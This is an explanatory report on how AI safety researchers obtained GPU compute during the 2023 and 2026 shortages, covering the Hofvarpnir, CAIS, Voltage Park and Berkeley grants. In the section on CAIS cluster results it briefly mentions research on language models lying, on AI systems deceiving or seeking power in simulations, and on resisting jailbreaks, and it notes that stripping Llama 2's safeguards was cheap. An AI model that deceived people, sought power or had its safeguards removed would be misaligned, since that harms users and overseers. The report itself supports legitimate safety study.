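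In Hao and colleagues' study, which covers the shortage, the median accepted paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight throughout 2022 to 2024. Over the same period, foundation-model papers grew from about 2% to 35% of papers accepted at the eight conferences. By the end of the shortage, many more people were doing this kind of research, with about as many GPUs per project as before. This is the best available sign that the shortage did not shut academics out of ordinary AI research.

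The count has several weaknesses, though. Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors, and where they could compare an author's answer with the paper, the answer was higher 46% of the time. Counting GPUs also ignores differences between chips, and industry was ahead in total processing power. Survivorship bias affects papers even more than surveys, since an experiment that needed 16 GPUs and never ran didn't produce a paper.

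The clearest reports of pressure in 2026 concern national supercomputers, which many universities share. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (October 2026) reports that AI research is adding to the load on Australia's already overstretched machines and forcing academics to use private facilities that may not suit their work. Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* (2026) reports that the government faces a "critical decision" about the future of one of those machines, Setonix.

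Britain is in a better position but may be heading the same way. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an evaluation of the country's two national AI supercomputers, which had supported 414 projects from 43 universities. The machines had enough capacity during the period studied, but demand was starting to look constrained as the government also gave startups time on them. In a separate survey of compute users, the two facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use. That share is probably too high, because the way the survey invited responses favoured people who already used them.

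A chip shortage is only one possible cause of this pressure. Salmon also reports that references to AI in British research grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% in five years. A safety lab applying for time on a national machine may now compete with researchers in those fields as well as with other computer scientists.

### How far this applies to safety research

CSET did not study safety researchers separately. Its main categories were computer vision, language processing, reinforcement learning, robotics and "other". In The Hill op-ed *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, Micah Musser, the lead author of the 2023 report, cited an estimate that safety made up about 2% of AI research. At that rate, about 11 of the 533 respondents would have worked on safety, too few to analyse. Nonprofits may be almost entirely missing, because all but two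 of the people who finished the survey placed themselves in academia, industry or government. Some nonprofit staff may have picked one of those labels, however.

Musser argued that safety research "isn't necessarily all that compute-intensive", citing adversarial attacks and interpretability. This is true of many projects, including much of the work that small groups did in 2023. But in the same op-ed, Musser described language models as the part of AI where computing needs had exploded, and the safety research that needs GPUs now largely studies language models. Groups that train or fine-tune them probably have more in common with the worried heavy users in CSET's survey than with its typical respondent. Hao and colleagues came closest to measuring the difference directly. They found that papers on security used fewer GPUs than other foundation-model papers, but the difference was not statistically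 significant.

The finding about talent probably applies to safety research too. EleutherAI named staff time as its biggest obstacle in 2023, and Apollo asked donors for money to hire people. The finding about data is less likely to apply, because many safety researchers study a model rather than a dataset. They may instead lack access to a company's weights, which was not one of the three resources CSET compared.

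CSET's findings on what researchers wanted from government may not apply to later years either. Respondents chose grants more often than compute, 325 to 268, and some explained that they would rather decide for themselves what to buy. But they answered in 2022, before the waitlists, and might have answered differently in early 2026, when a compute budget did not guarantee an available node.

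## The compute clusters that funders paid for

A funder can pay for a cluster and let safety groups use it, instead of giving them money to find GPUs. Open Philanthropy paid for one in 2022, before the shortage, and CAIS was offering another to researchers by March 2023. That autumn, a cryptocurrency billionaire's fund bought far more GPUs than either cluster had, to rent out to customers of all kinds. In 2025, Open Philanthropy made another compute grant, this time directly to a university.

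| Cluster or grant | Known funder | Date | Amount | GPUs | Owned or rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofvarpnir Studios | Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | $1.44 million over three years | Perhaps about 50 | Owned |
| CAIS | Open Philanthropy, through general support | Running by March 2023 | Unknown | 256 A100s | Rented |
| Voltage Park | Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund | October 2023 | About $500 million | About 24,000 H100s | Owned |
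| Jacob Steinhardt's lab, UC Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | May 2025 | $2.59 million over three years | Unknown | Unknown |

### Hofvarpnir Studios

Shauna Kravec and Nova DasSarma founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a small nonprofit, in 2021 to run GPUs for safety researchers. DasSarma, who also worked on computing infrastructure at Anthropic, described its origins in a 2022 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Kravec had bought a powerful graphics card, mostly for gaming. Some of the couple's friends did safety research and were struggling to get compute at their own labs, so they connected to Kravec's home computer and ran experiments on the card. DasSarma and Kravec thought it was ridiculous that no organisation was doing this.

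Hofvarpnir Studios received its first grant, $50,000 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, in mid-2021. By then it had set up a small cluster and was helping people run experiments on it. Open Philanthropy followed with $1,443,540 over three years for a cluster to serve two groups at UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning lab and researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The award was made in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, according to the grants database of Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy.

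GPUs could be hard to get even then. DasSarma said that just before a conference deadline "all the compute's gone", including Amazon's A100 nodes. This temporary shortage recurred with the academic calendar, and a lab with its own machines could avoid much of it.

Hofvarpnir bought its hardware. Its tax data, published on the site Siviq, show an asset worth $1,185,481 at the end of 2022, equal to 82% of the Open Philanthropy grant. The 2023 data list the same amount as equipment and show that Hofvarpnir had begun to write off the cost. Hofvarpnir most likely paid for the servers in 2022 and put them into use in 2023. If so, the researchers got a cluster in the middle of the shortage because a funder had acted before the shortage began.

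The tax data don't give the number of GPUs, but GPU prices allow a rough estimate. DasSarma said an A100 cost about $24,000, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that a server with eight of them cost just under $200,000. At either price, $1,185,481 would buy about six servers, or 48 GPUs, with nothing left for storage or a network to connect them. Hofvarpnir may instead have bought a larger number of cheaper cards. DasSarma described its machines as "all over the place", with different graphics cards, processors and amounts of memory.

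If the cluster did have 48 A100s, the grant paid for

48 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 3 years ≈ 1.26 million GPU-hours.

That works out at $1.14 per GPU-hour if the GPUs were always in use and $2.29 if they were busy half the time. Smaller clouds charged between $1.10 and $2.33 for an A100 in June 2023, so owning the hardware may have saved little compared with the cheapest rental, though it was still much cheaper than renting from Google, Microsoft or AWS. Steinhardt's lab also didn't have to depend on a cheap cloud having A100s available, and the servers would still work after the three years were up.

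Kravec and DasSarma spent their first grant on components and assembled the machines themselves. One rack was a centimetre narrower than advertised, and a server fit only after they removed its faceplate. DasSarma concluded that it was better to pay an integrator, a company that delivers finished servers, because their time was scarcer than money.

In 2022, Hofvarpnir was working with Steinhardt, CHAI, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. It looked for users who worked entirely on safety and had already published in the field. DasSarma did not claim to be an expert on safety and planned to ask existing users who else should have access.

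Hofvarpnir also tried to use GPUs that labs already owned. DasSarma gave the example of a lab where every researcher has one A100 and runs experiments a fifth of the time. A researcher with several experiments has to run them one after another, although most of the lab's other GPUs are idle. Hofvarpnir's scheduling software treated machines in different places as a single pool, so Steinhardt could use CHAI's GPUs when CHAI didn't need them. This worked best for batches of separate experiments. A single large job still had to fit on machines with a fast connection between them, and DasSarma acknowledged that splitting GPUs between sites limited the size of such a job.

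Little public information is available about the results. In its filing for 2024, as Siviq reproduces it, Hofvarpnir said that Steinhardt's lab and dozens of independent researchers used the cluster, and that the cluster had helped people publish safety research. It did not say how many papers. An earlier description on Cause IQ, another nonprofit database, also names CHAI as a user. CHAI may have stopped using the cluster, or Hofvarpnir may have shortened the text.

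Hofvarpnir's servers were paid for, but it still had to raise money every year to run them. In 2024 it had no paid staff, its two founders each reported working half an hour a week, and its largest bill was $70,142 for colocation. Apart from the hardware, it had about $185,000 at the end of 2022, $10,924 a year later and $3,216 at the end of 2024, enough for about 17 days of colocation. It earned $54,716 from its services in 2023, so some users were probably paying towards the costs. In 2024 it relied on $66,500 in donations.

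### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The funding for the CAIS cluster is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy lists general support grants to CAIS of $5,160,000 in November 2022, $4,025,729 in 2023 and $1,866,559 in October 2023, a total of about $11.1 million. A nonprofit can spend general support as it likes, so some of this money may have gone towards GPUs. None of the grant descriptions mentions a cluster, though, and outsiders can't tell how much was spent on one.

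The October 2023 award was an exit grant, a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other funders. According to the grant description on Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety, it was meant to provide about one year of operational support. It would not have covered the cluster for that long at market prices:

256 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $1.10 ≈ $2.5 million a year.

The $1.10 figure is the lowest A100 rental price from June 2023. CAIS was still running the cluster in 2024, so it presumably had other donors, a large discount, or both. Schmidt Sciences is one possible donor, though the evidence that it paid for GPUs is only circumstantial. It supported a CAIS competition for safety benchmarks, and CAIS later reserved new places on the cluster for Schmidt Sciences grantees.

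The CAIS cluster was running early in the shortage or before it. Longterm Wiki (2026) cites an archived CAIS page from 15 March 2023 that already advertised 256 A100s. The first reports of rationing at Microsoft appeared at about that time, so CAIS must have arranged at least some of the capacity earlier, though it is unclear how much earlier.

CAIS rented the servers from Oracle's cloud. The CAIS application form describes A100s with 80 GB of memory and a network that carried 1,600 gigabits per second between nodes. The cluster suited jobs that needed two connected nodes, which small groups found hard to rent in 2023. A professor with a CAIS account could request just two nodes of the shared cluster.

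The application form and CAIS's own description of the cluster both give its size as 256 GPUs, which is 32 nodes of eight. WEKA, which sells CAIS its storage software, refers to "an initial 10-node cluster", which would have 80 GPUs. The two figures are probably compatible. CAIS most likely installed the new software on ten of the 32 nodes first, though it could also have been renting fewer nodes at the time.

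#### Sharing the cluster

Users shared the GPUs through SLURM, a program that many universities also use for their clusters. A researcher submits a job and specifies how many GPUs it needs, and SLURM queues the job until that many are free. This let CAIS serve people with very different needs. Steven Basart of CAIS told WEKA that some users did reinforcement learning and ran many simulations at once, each on one GPU. Others studied how robust, transparent or interpretable language models were.

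The first bottleneck was storage. A training run may read millions of small files, and the system has to look up each file's location before reading it. The storage CAIS first rented from Oracle couldn't keep up with these lookups, and there were already delays with an average of 30 researchers on the cluster at once. Users made the delays worse by saving their own copies of the same datasets, or copying them to every node to avoid the slow storage. One user unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of synthetic data. Meanwhile, about 70% of the space on the fast disks inside the GPU servers was empty.

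CAIS installed software that combined those disks into one shared store and set a storage limit for each researcher. WEKA reports that this cut the cost of cloud storage by 90%, made storage five times faster and let the cluster grow to more than 200 users. WEKA was advertising its own product, and faster storage can't have been the only reason for the growth, since CAIS also had to admit the extra people. Basart's account of the problem is believable because it is detailed and reflects badly on the system CAIS had chosen.

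More users also meant fewer GPUs for each. With 30 people on the cluster, its 256 GPUs came to about eight per person, or one full node. With 200 people, they came to slightly more than one GPU per person. Sharing the cluster could work only if most people needed GPUs for short periods and didn't all need them before the same conference deadline.

#### Who could get access

CAIS never charged its users, but it became more selective. At first it gave priority to professors. Its website lists 16 of the professors it supported, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, ETH Zurich and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Some of them had their own compute. David Krueger's group at Cambridge, which had received $200,000 for computing, produced at least one of the papers on CAIS's list. David Bau's lab at Northeastern, which uses nonprofit clusters for its largest experiments,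 contributed to five of the papers on the list.

The later restriction to Schmidt Sciences grantees covered only new outside applications, so existing users may have kept their accounts. Access for new outside applicants now depended on one funder's decisions, and an independent researcher funded only by the Long-Term Future Fund, for example, could no longer apply.

CAIS has closed its application form, but the form is undated, so it is unclear whether the closure came before or after the Schmidt Sciences rule. CAIS may have stopped needing the form, because it asks Schmidt Sciences grantees to apply by email.

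#### What researchers did with it

By the end of 2024, the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers with more than 4,000 citations, according to *AISN #45* (2024), the Center for AI Safety newsletter's review of the year. Of those papers, 77 were from 2024, leaving 32 from earlier years. Papers usually appear months after the experiments, so some of the 2024 papers must have come from work done in 2023, when GPUs were scarcest.

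One group used the cluster to build a lie detector for language models, which asks a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and uses the answers to judge whether the model was lying. Another found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. A third project measured how often AI systems deceive or seek power in complex simulated environments. An assessment of the trustworthiness of OpenAI's GPT models won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2023. In 2024, researchers used the cluster to study how to make models forget dangerous knowledge, how to protect them against unforeseen failures, and whether compressing a model makes it less trustworthy.

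CAIS also used the cluster for its own research. Its staff and several outside collaborators produced HarmBench, a standard set of tests for how well a model resists attempts to make it behave harmfully. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. A few other papers on CAIS's list are closer to ordinary computer security, such as two on finding software flaws and detecting malicious Android apps.

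If all 256 GPUs ran continuously from mid-March 2023 to the end of 2024, they provided about 4 million GPU-hours, or about 37,000 for each of the 109 papers. At $1.10 per GPU-hour, that is about $41,000 per paper, close to the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund at the time. This per-paper estimate includes idle hours and projects that never led to a paper. The cost of individual projects varied enormously. At the low end, removing Llama 2's safeguards cost a few hundred dollars.

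Some of the 109 papers would have appeared without the cluster. CAIS says the research would otherwise have been "computationally prohibitive", but a professor at Stanford or Berkeley could often have used another machine, run a smaller experiment or waited. The cluster probably made the most difference to people with fewer alternatives. Joshua Clymer, the newcomer who rented A100s with a $1,500 grant, is an author of one of the papers on the list. If that paper came from the same project, the project also used donated GPUs, and its full cost was more than $1,500.

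### Voltage Park

Jed McCaleb, who created the Mt. Gox exchange and helped build Ripple and Stellar, made a fortune in cryptocurrency. In October 2023 Voltage Park, a new cloud company he backed, announced that it had bought about 24,000 H100s for roughly $500 million. Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* reports that the company planned to install them in Texas, Virginia and Washington and have them all running by about February 2024.

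The purchase was far larger than anything funders had bought for safety research. Voltage Park had about 94 times as many GPUs as CAIS, and each H100 trained models more than twice as fast as an A100, so one percent of its stock would have provided about twice the computing power of the whole CAIS cluster. The reported $500 million comes to about $20,800 per GPU, well below the roughly $33,000 that an H100 typically cost, so either Voltage Park got a very good deal or the reported total was a loose estimate.

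Voltage Park owned its GPUs and rented them to customers. The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's philanthropic organisation, owned all of the company and was to receive any profit. Silicon UK and *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* both called Voltage Park itself a nonprofit, which could be misleading because it charged for its services like any other cloud company. A safety group that used Voltage Park was a paying customer, and there was no sign that it would pay less than a startup.

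Voltage Park's terms were still unusually good for small customers. They could rent one to eight H100s by the hour, with prices starting at $1.89 per GPU-hour. Lambda charged that little only on three-year contracts. The six-week project on eight H100s would have cost about $15,200 at Voltage Park's starting price, compared with $20,900 at Lambda's on-demand rate. Customers who needed more could lease up to 248 GPUs short-term or up to 4,088 for a year, both with a fast InfiniBand network between nodes. A group that wanted two connected nodes for a few weeks could apparently have rented them.

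Voltage Park aimed at a broad market and named universities and nonprofits among its intended customers. Its chief executive, Eric Park, complained that AI founders and research teams had to "wait months or pay exorbitant sums" for the latest hardware. But the company first served a few selected startups, including the chatbot company Character AI and the biotechnology company Atomic AI. Other startups, nonprofits and research institutions had to wait until January 2024. Waits for H100s elsewhere had shortened considerably by late February, so small groups got access to Voltage Park only as the worst of the shortage was ending.

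Neither account of the launch names a safety group among the customers. Some safety groups may have rented GPUs there later without anyone reporting it, since a lab has no reason to announce which cloud it uses. They could also have benefited indirectly if Voltage Park's prices pushed other clouds to offer better terms. However, the purchase did not increase the world's supply of H100s, because Nvidia was selling all it could make and other companies would have bought these 24,000 if Voltage Park had not. McCaleb's money could still change the minimum number of GPUs a customer had to rent and the minimum rental period.

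### The 2025 grant to UC Berkeley

In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 over three years for Steinhardt's lab, 79% more than it had given Hofvarpnir. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* describes the grant as a follow-up to the one from March 2022. This time the money went to the university, with no separate nonprofit to run the machines.

The 2025 grant was to support the lab "in purchasing compute", which could mean buying servers or paying a cloud provider for GPU-hours. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had written of creating and maintaining a cluster, which clearly meant hardware. The vaguer 2025 wording might suggest rental, or it might have left the choice to Steinhardt. The three-year term would suit either a long cloud contract or servers and their running costs.

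One-year contracts for H100s cost $1.80 to $2.10 per GPU-hour in the spring of 2025. At those prices, the lab could have used the grant to rent 47 to 55 H100s continuously for three years, or six to seven nodes. At the 2023 purchase price of about $33,000 each, the whole grant would have bought 78 H100s, but paying for servers, power and repairs would have reduced that number considerably. Either way, the lab would have had about as many GPUs as Hofvarpnir probably had, and much faster ones.

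The choice mattered more when GPUs ran short again in 2026. A lab that had bought servers, or signed for three years, would not have been affected. If Steinhardt's lab was renting a year at a time, it would have had to renew during the new shortage. At March's price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, the same grant would pay for only about 42 GPUs.

Access is narrower than it was at Hofvarpnir. The grant covers Steinhardt, the lab's graduate students and other people affiliated with UC Berkeley, while Hofvarpnir also served dozens of independent researchers. CHAI's researchers could qualify because they are at Berkeley, but an independent researcher elsewhere would need the lab to take them on as a collaborator. The funding runs until 2028. Neither the lab's results nor the number of GPUs it obtained is public yet.

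## Whether the shortage turned funders toward owned or pooled hardware

Several funders have paid for shared clusters for safety researchers, or have offered to pay for GPUs that researchers will own. The 2023 shortage seems an obvious explanation. Funders would have switched to paying for hardware or pools because the money they gave researchers for compute no longer reliably bought GPUs.

The evidence is mostly against the claim that the 2023 shortage turned funders toward owned or pooled hardware. If it had, shared clusters should have been rare before 2023 and more common afterwards, and the people behind them should have mentioned waitlists or late deliveries. Funders should also have relied less on cash and credits, and the clusters should be hard to explain in any other way. The case is better for 2026, when GPUs ran short again and one funder cited rising prices and unreliable access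 as reasons for researchers to own their hardware.

### Before, during and after 2023

Open Philanthropy made its grant to Hofvarpnir eight months before ChatGPT's release, and other people were already discussing the same idea. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, the forum post that proposed a shared cluster independent of universities, appears to date from early 2022. The discussion fits that date, since one commenter's example of an expensive purchase is a single A100 and nobody mentions the H100 or a waiting list.

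The poster thought that deciding who got access could become political and that groups with large university clusters might not need the service. The poster also knew of nobody willing to run it, although Hofvarpnir had been running a similar service on a small scale since 2021.

A commenter argued against running a cluster and suggested that a funder instead set up one organisation inside Google's cloud, let researchers apply to join, and pay the bills that kept many of them out of Google's free TPU programme. The poster agreed that this was probably better for now, but thought a cluster would be safer in the longer run because Google could end its programme at any time. The commenter replied that if that happened, researchers would be no worse off than before and would change plans for a while or pay normal prices, whereas a cluster would become steadily more obsolete.

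The shortage weakened that reply, since a researcher who lost donated chips in 2023 might not have found GPUs at a normal price. It weakened the proposal itself less. According to Google, TPUs were still available in 2023, so researchers willing to adapt their software might have benefited from the proposal.

CAIS was offering its cluster by March 2023, so it had probably begun planning before most people knew of a shortage. No cluster for safety groups is known to have started later that year. Voltage Park bought its H100s at the height of the shortage, but for a broad market.

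Harvard's Kempner Institute also bought H100s in 2023, with money it had secured earlier. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) traces the institute's hardware spending to a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, which supported its launch in autumn 2022. A Yale task force, citing a senior Harvard professor, put the share for computing at $150 million over 15 years, including engineers' salaries.

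Open Philanthropy made its next compute grant for safety research, to Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley, in May 2025, when H100s were easy to rent and getting cheaper. The three-year grant to Hofvarpnir would have run out around March 2025, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes the new grant as its successor. The new grant might still be a late reaction to the 2023 shortage, but a renewal explains the timing just as well.

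### The reasons that funders and operators gave

In 2023, people who bought or pooled GPUs because of the shortage tended to say so. Gajewski and Conrad complained of long contracts and months-long lead times when they invited startups to share a cluster. Reuters' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips* reports that Voltage Park planned to offer low-cost computing to help relieve the shortage of AI chips.

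The people who ran clusters for safety research mostly talked about issues other than the shortage. On its website, for example, the Center for AI Safety cites the cost and difficulty of running large models. On its application form, it said it hoped the cluster would allow otherwise infeasible research, which could refer to cost, scarcity or both.

Steven Basart's remarks to the storage company WEKA are more useful because a dated version of that case study exists. WEKA's *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024) appeared around April 2024, so Basart was probably speaking during the shortage or soon after it. He argued for pooling on the basis of cost and didn't mention waitlists. But CAIS already had its GPUs by then and may not have had to think much about waitlists.

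Hofvarpnir is a partial exception, since Nova DasSarma complained that GPUs ran out before conference deadlines. But that was in 2022, and those deadline shortages would have been a reason for a cluster even if Nvidia had had enough chips to meet demand.

Open Philanthropy's reasons are unknown. Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* (2022) gives little more than the amount, the purpose and the intended users, and the description of the 2025 grant is equally short. Neither mentions a shortage, but descriptions this brief would probably have left it out even if it had been a reason.

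### Cash and credits after the shortage

Funders kept giving money during the shortage. According to Manifund, Apollo Research had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before Manifund's regrantors added their own money.

Open Philanthropy was still offering to pay for cloud computing in its $40 million call for technical safety research in February 2025, with grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. The *Request for Proposals* lists cloud providers' fees among the research expenses the funder would cover, alongside API access and human data, and promises faster decisions on some of these applications. A graduate student who needed more compute for a more ambitious project could apply. The list does not include servers, although an applicant could presumably have requested them under "other research expenses" or in a start-up package for a new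 lab.

By February 2025 money could buy GPU time again, so the call is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy would have preferred in 2023. It shows that the shortage had not made the funder permanently reluctant to give cash. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship at the renamed funder, says the funder's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. The Berkeley compute grant would be less than 2% of that. Many of the other grants presumably also paid for compute, but as one item in a larger budget.

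The largest grant so far does not fix the split between GPUs and other spending. In 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Resolution, the organisation that Timaeus joined. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides it into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and compute needs. Some of the $52 million is tied to hiring, and Resolution can also spend the base on compute, so the $52 million should not be read as a compute budget.

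Resolution wants GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. It also wants "tokens", meaning paid use of AI models to help with its theoretical work, so not all of its compute spending will go to GPUs. The sum could still be large, since a tenth of the grant would be $16 million, six times what Berkeley received in 2025. Resolution doesn't say whether it will buy or rent hardware.

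Companies also still offer credits. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models, to people doing safety research on open-weight models. Recipients don't have to search for a free node if Tinker supports their experiment.

According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years, which British cloud companies will provide. Because the pledge is for computing rather than cash, it fits the supposed turn toward owned or pooled hardware better than most of the grants above. But Nvidia makes the chips, so its choice to give computing is weak evidence of what a charity with only money to give would do.

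### The 2026 proposals to buy

The strongest support for a link between scarcity and ownership is the Foresight Institute's call for "local compute", which closed on 31 October 2026. Foresight warns that rental prices are rising and that access may become unreliable, since cloud companies or a government might decide that someone else could make better use of the GPUs. It wants designs for small clusters that people can own and run without expert knowledge, and it urges people to act while compute is "still available and affordable" compared with next year's prices. This is very close to the reasoning that funders are supposed to have followed in 2023.

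However, the call came three years later, in a different shortage, and Foresight had other motives. It lists security before price, because renters may expose their data to outsiders. It has also long been committed to open technology and objects to five companies holding, by its count, 71% of the world's AI compute. With those beliefs, it would want local clusters even if GPUs were plentiful.

The grants are also small, typically $30,000 to $100,000. At the 2023 price of about $33,000 each, $100,000 would buy three H100s, with no money left for a server to house them. Foresight is mainly asking for prototypes and business plans that others could copy, and some applicants might lower their costs by selling idle computing time. Its reviews take about three months, so the results won't be known until early 2027.

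Tyler John's *Just Compute*, an undated forum proposal, proposes a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and share them among academics and nonprofits doing socially useful research. John hoped this would give researchers less reason to join frontier companies, and would slow those companies down by leaving them fewer chips to buy.

One reader asked why a nonprofit should buy chips and run a data centre as well as judge grant applications, and why researchers would not prefer money they could spend on any cloud or on something else. The objection is fair, and CSET's respondents also chose grants more often than compute when asked what they wanted from government. Another commenter replied that if AI systems become able to do valuable research by themselves, an hour of GPU time could become worth far more than it costs today. Chips would then gain value, but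 ordinary credits would not, because they are only money set aside for computing.

When someone raised the cost, John conceded that running a data centre was probably "way too much overhead". His original reasons for owning hardware were to make sure that compute was available and to take chips from the frontier companies. Rented GPUs might only displace other cloud customers, who could be academics too. No funder appears to have adopted the plan.

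Harvard may spend about $25 million on a computing cluster roughly as large as the Kempner Institute's, which has about 1,100 GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, estimated that the purchase could double Harvard's AI computing capacity. Sabatini and an anonymous second source cautioned that the $25 million figure was not final.

The sum works out at about $22,700 per GPU. Renting 1,100 H100s at March 2026's one-year price of $2.35 an hour would cost

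1,100 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.35 ≈ $22.6 million a year.

If the GPUs are comparable to H100s, buying them would cost Harvard about as much as renting them for 13 months, not counting power and staff. At that price, a university that expects to use a cluster for several years could prefer to buy even if it didn't fear a shortage. Sabatini's explanation was that demand on campus was "essentially infinite" and that a large cluster would let researchers use many GPUs for months at a time. The whole university would share the cluster. Flavio du Pin Calmon's lab, which had to turn to IBM in 2025, might benefit, but so would chemists and economists.

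### Other explanations for the clusters

The savings from sharing hardware, which a pool would have offered in any year, explain the CAIS cluster at least as well as the shortage does. An annual rent of $2.5 million comes to roughly $12,500 for each of 200 users, while a researcher who signed a one-year contract for a single node of H100s in late 2023 paid about $210,000.

A shortage of engineers, which both the forum poster and WEKA mention, also favours pools, because one team can maintain everyone's machines. But it discourages ownership, because someone has to install and repair bought servers, whereas a cloud provider includes most of that work in the rent. CAIS chose to share a cluster without owning the servers, as one would expect from an operator worried about both cost and staff.

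Security concerns, by contrast, favor owned hardware. A group that wants to keep sensitive data or model weights away from a cloud company gains little from a rented pool, where it also shares machines with strangers. This could explain some of the interest in local hardware in 2026, but it does not seem to have motivated the earlier clusters.

The loss of FTX's money is harder to separate from the shortage. The cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Its charitable Future Fund, which had quickly become a major funder of AI safety, stopped making grants. Funders with less to spend have more reason to share machines, but they are also less able to pay for a cluster up front. This complicates the evidence on timing, because the lack of new clusters for safety groups in late 2023 could mean that funders saw no need for one or that they wanted one but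 couldn't afford it.

By 2026 funders had far more money, which could explain larger compute budgets even if the shortage had no effect. Resolution notes that Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million only six weeks after a first conversation.

After the shortage, falling rental prices removed much of the financial case for buying GPUs. The table shows how long a group could have rented an H100 on one-year contracts for $33,000, the chip's price in 2023.

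| Period | One-year contract price per GPU-hour | Months of rent that $33,000 covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $3.00 | 15 |
| Late 2024 | $2.00 | 23 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | 27 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | 19 |

*The calculation keeps the purchase price at its 2023 level and leaves out the rest of the server, power and staff, so buying would take longer to pay off than the table suggests.*

A funder considering the choice in 2024 or 2025 could see that rental prices were falling and that the previous year's buyers had overpaid. Even if the shortage had persuaded some funders to buy, falling prices gave them a good reason to reconsider before they did. The rise in rental prices in 2026 makes buying more attractive again, which fits the timing of Foresight's call. However, waits for new chips tend to be long when rental prices are high, so hardware is hardest to buy when owning it is most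 attractive.

### What each kind of supply protects against

A cash grant does not protect a group from rising prices or from cloud providers running out of GPUs. Credits in dollars are no better, and may be worse because they tie the group to one company. A donor can remove the price risk by promising a number of GPU-hours instead of a sum of money. This matters for a pledge that lasts as long as Nvidia's. If rents doubled, a pledge fixed at $50 million a year would buy half as many hours.

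A fixed contract guarantees a group its price and its GPUs only until it expires. A group that signed for one node of H100s in spring 2025 at about $1.95 per GPU-hour would have paid about $137,000 for the year and kept its GPUs when on-demand capacity sold out early in 2026. But it would then have had to renew at around $2.35, making the second year about $28,000 more expensive, with no guarantee that its provider would still rent out a single node.

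Longer contracts only postpone the need to rent again at the market price. Lambda's three-year price in late 2023 was $1.89. A customer who accepted it would have paid more than the market rate in October 2025 and less in March 2026. The customer would then have needed a new contract in late 2026, during the next shortage. Few safety groups could have signed a three-year contract.

A lab that buys a server can use it until it breaks or becomes too slow to be worth the electricity, which is longer than most rental contracts last. No provider can raise the price or give the server to a bigger customer. Hofvarpnir's researchers had this protection in 2023. However, an owner still has to pay for power and space every year and can't add GPUs quickly if a project grows.

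Buying hardware is a poor response to a shortage that has already begun, because the buyer joins the same queue as everyone else. At the worst of the 2023 shortage, an H100 took 8 to 11 months to arrive. A funder who ordered in August 2023 could have expected delivery between April and July 2024, by which time waits for new orders had fallen to three or four months. Some of those orders probably arrived early as supply improved, but they would still have missed the months when they were most needed. Larger buyers, such as the Kempner Institute and Voltage Park, could get hardware sooner.

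Pooling keeps a group from paying for idle GPUs, but it doesn't add any, so when the pool is full, members wait for one another instead of for a cloud provider. Stanford's Marlowe, for example, has 248 H100s for more than 190 research groups, according to Stanford's *From the lab*, or about 1.3 GPUs per group if every group wants them at once.

Operators can limit the queue in several ways, each with a drawback. They can buy spare capacity, but this raises the price. Gajewski and Conrad considered keeping 10% more GPUs than their members needed, so that somebody could run a small experiment at short notice, and calculated that this would add 10% to the hourly price. Operators can also restrict who joins, as CAIS did, or cap each person's use. The Harvard Crimson reports that the Kempner Institute's standard limit is 16 GPUs per user at a time, which is just enough for full fine-tuning of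 a 70-billion-parameter model, but not on long texts.

Pooled access also depends on how secure the operator's own supply is. Steinhardt's lab and CHAI could have kept using Hofvarpnir's servers after its grant ended, provided someone paid the running costs. CAIS rents its cluster from Oracle, so when the contract comes up for renewal, every researcher on the cluster is exposed to current prices and availability at the same time.
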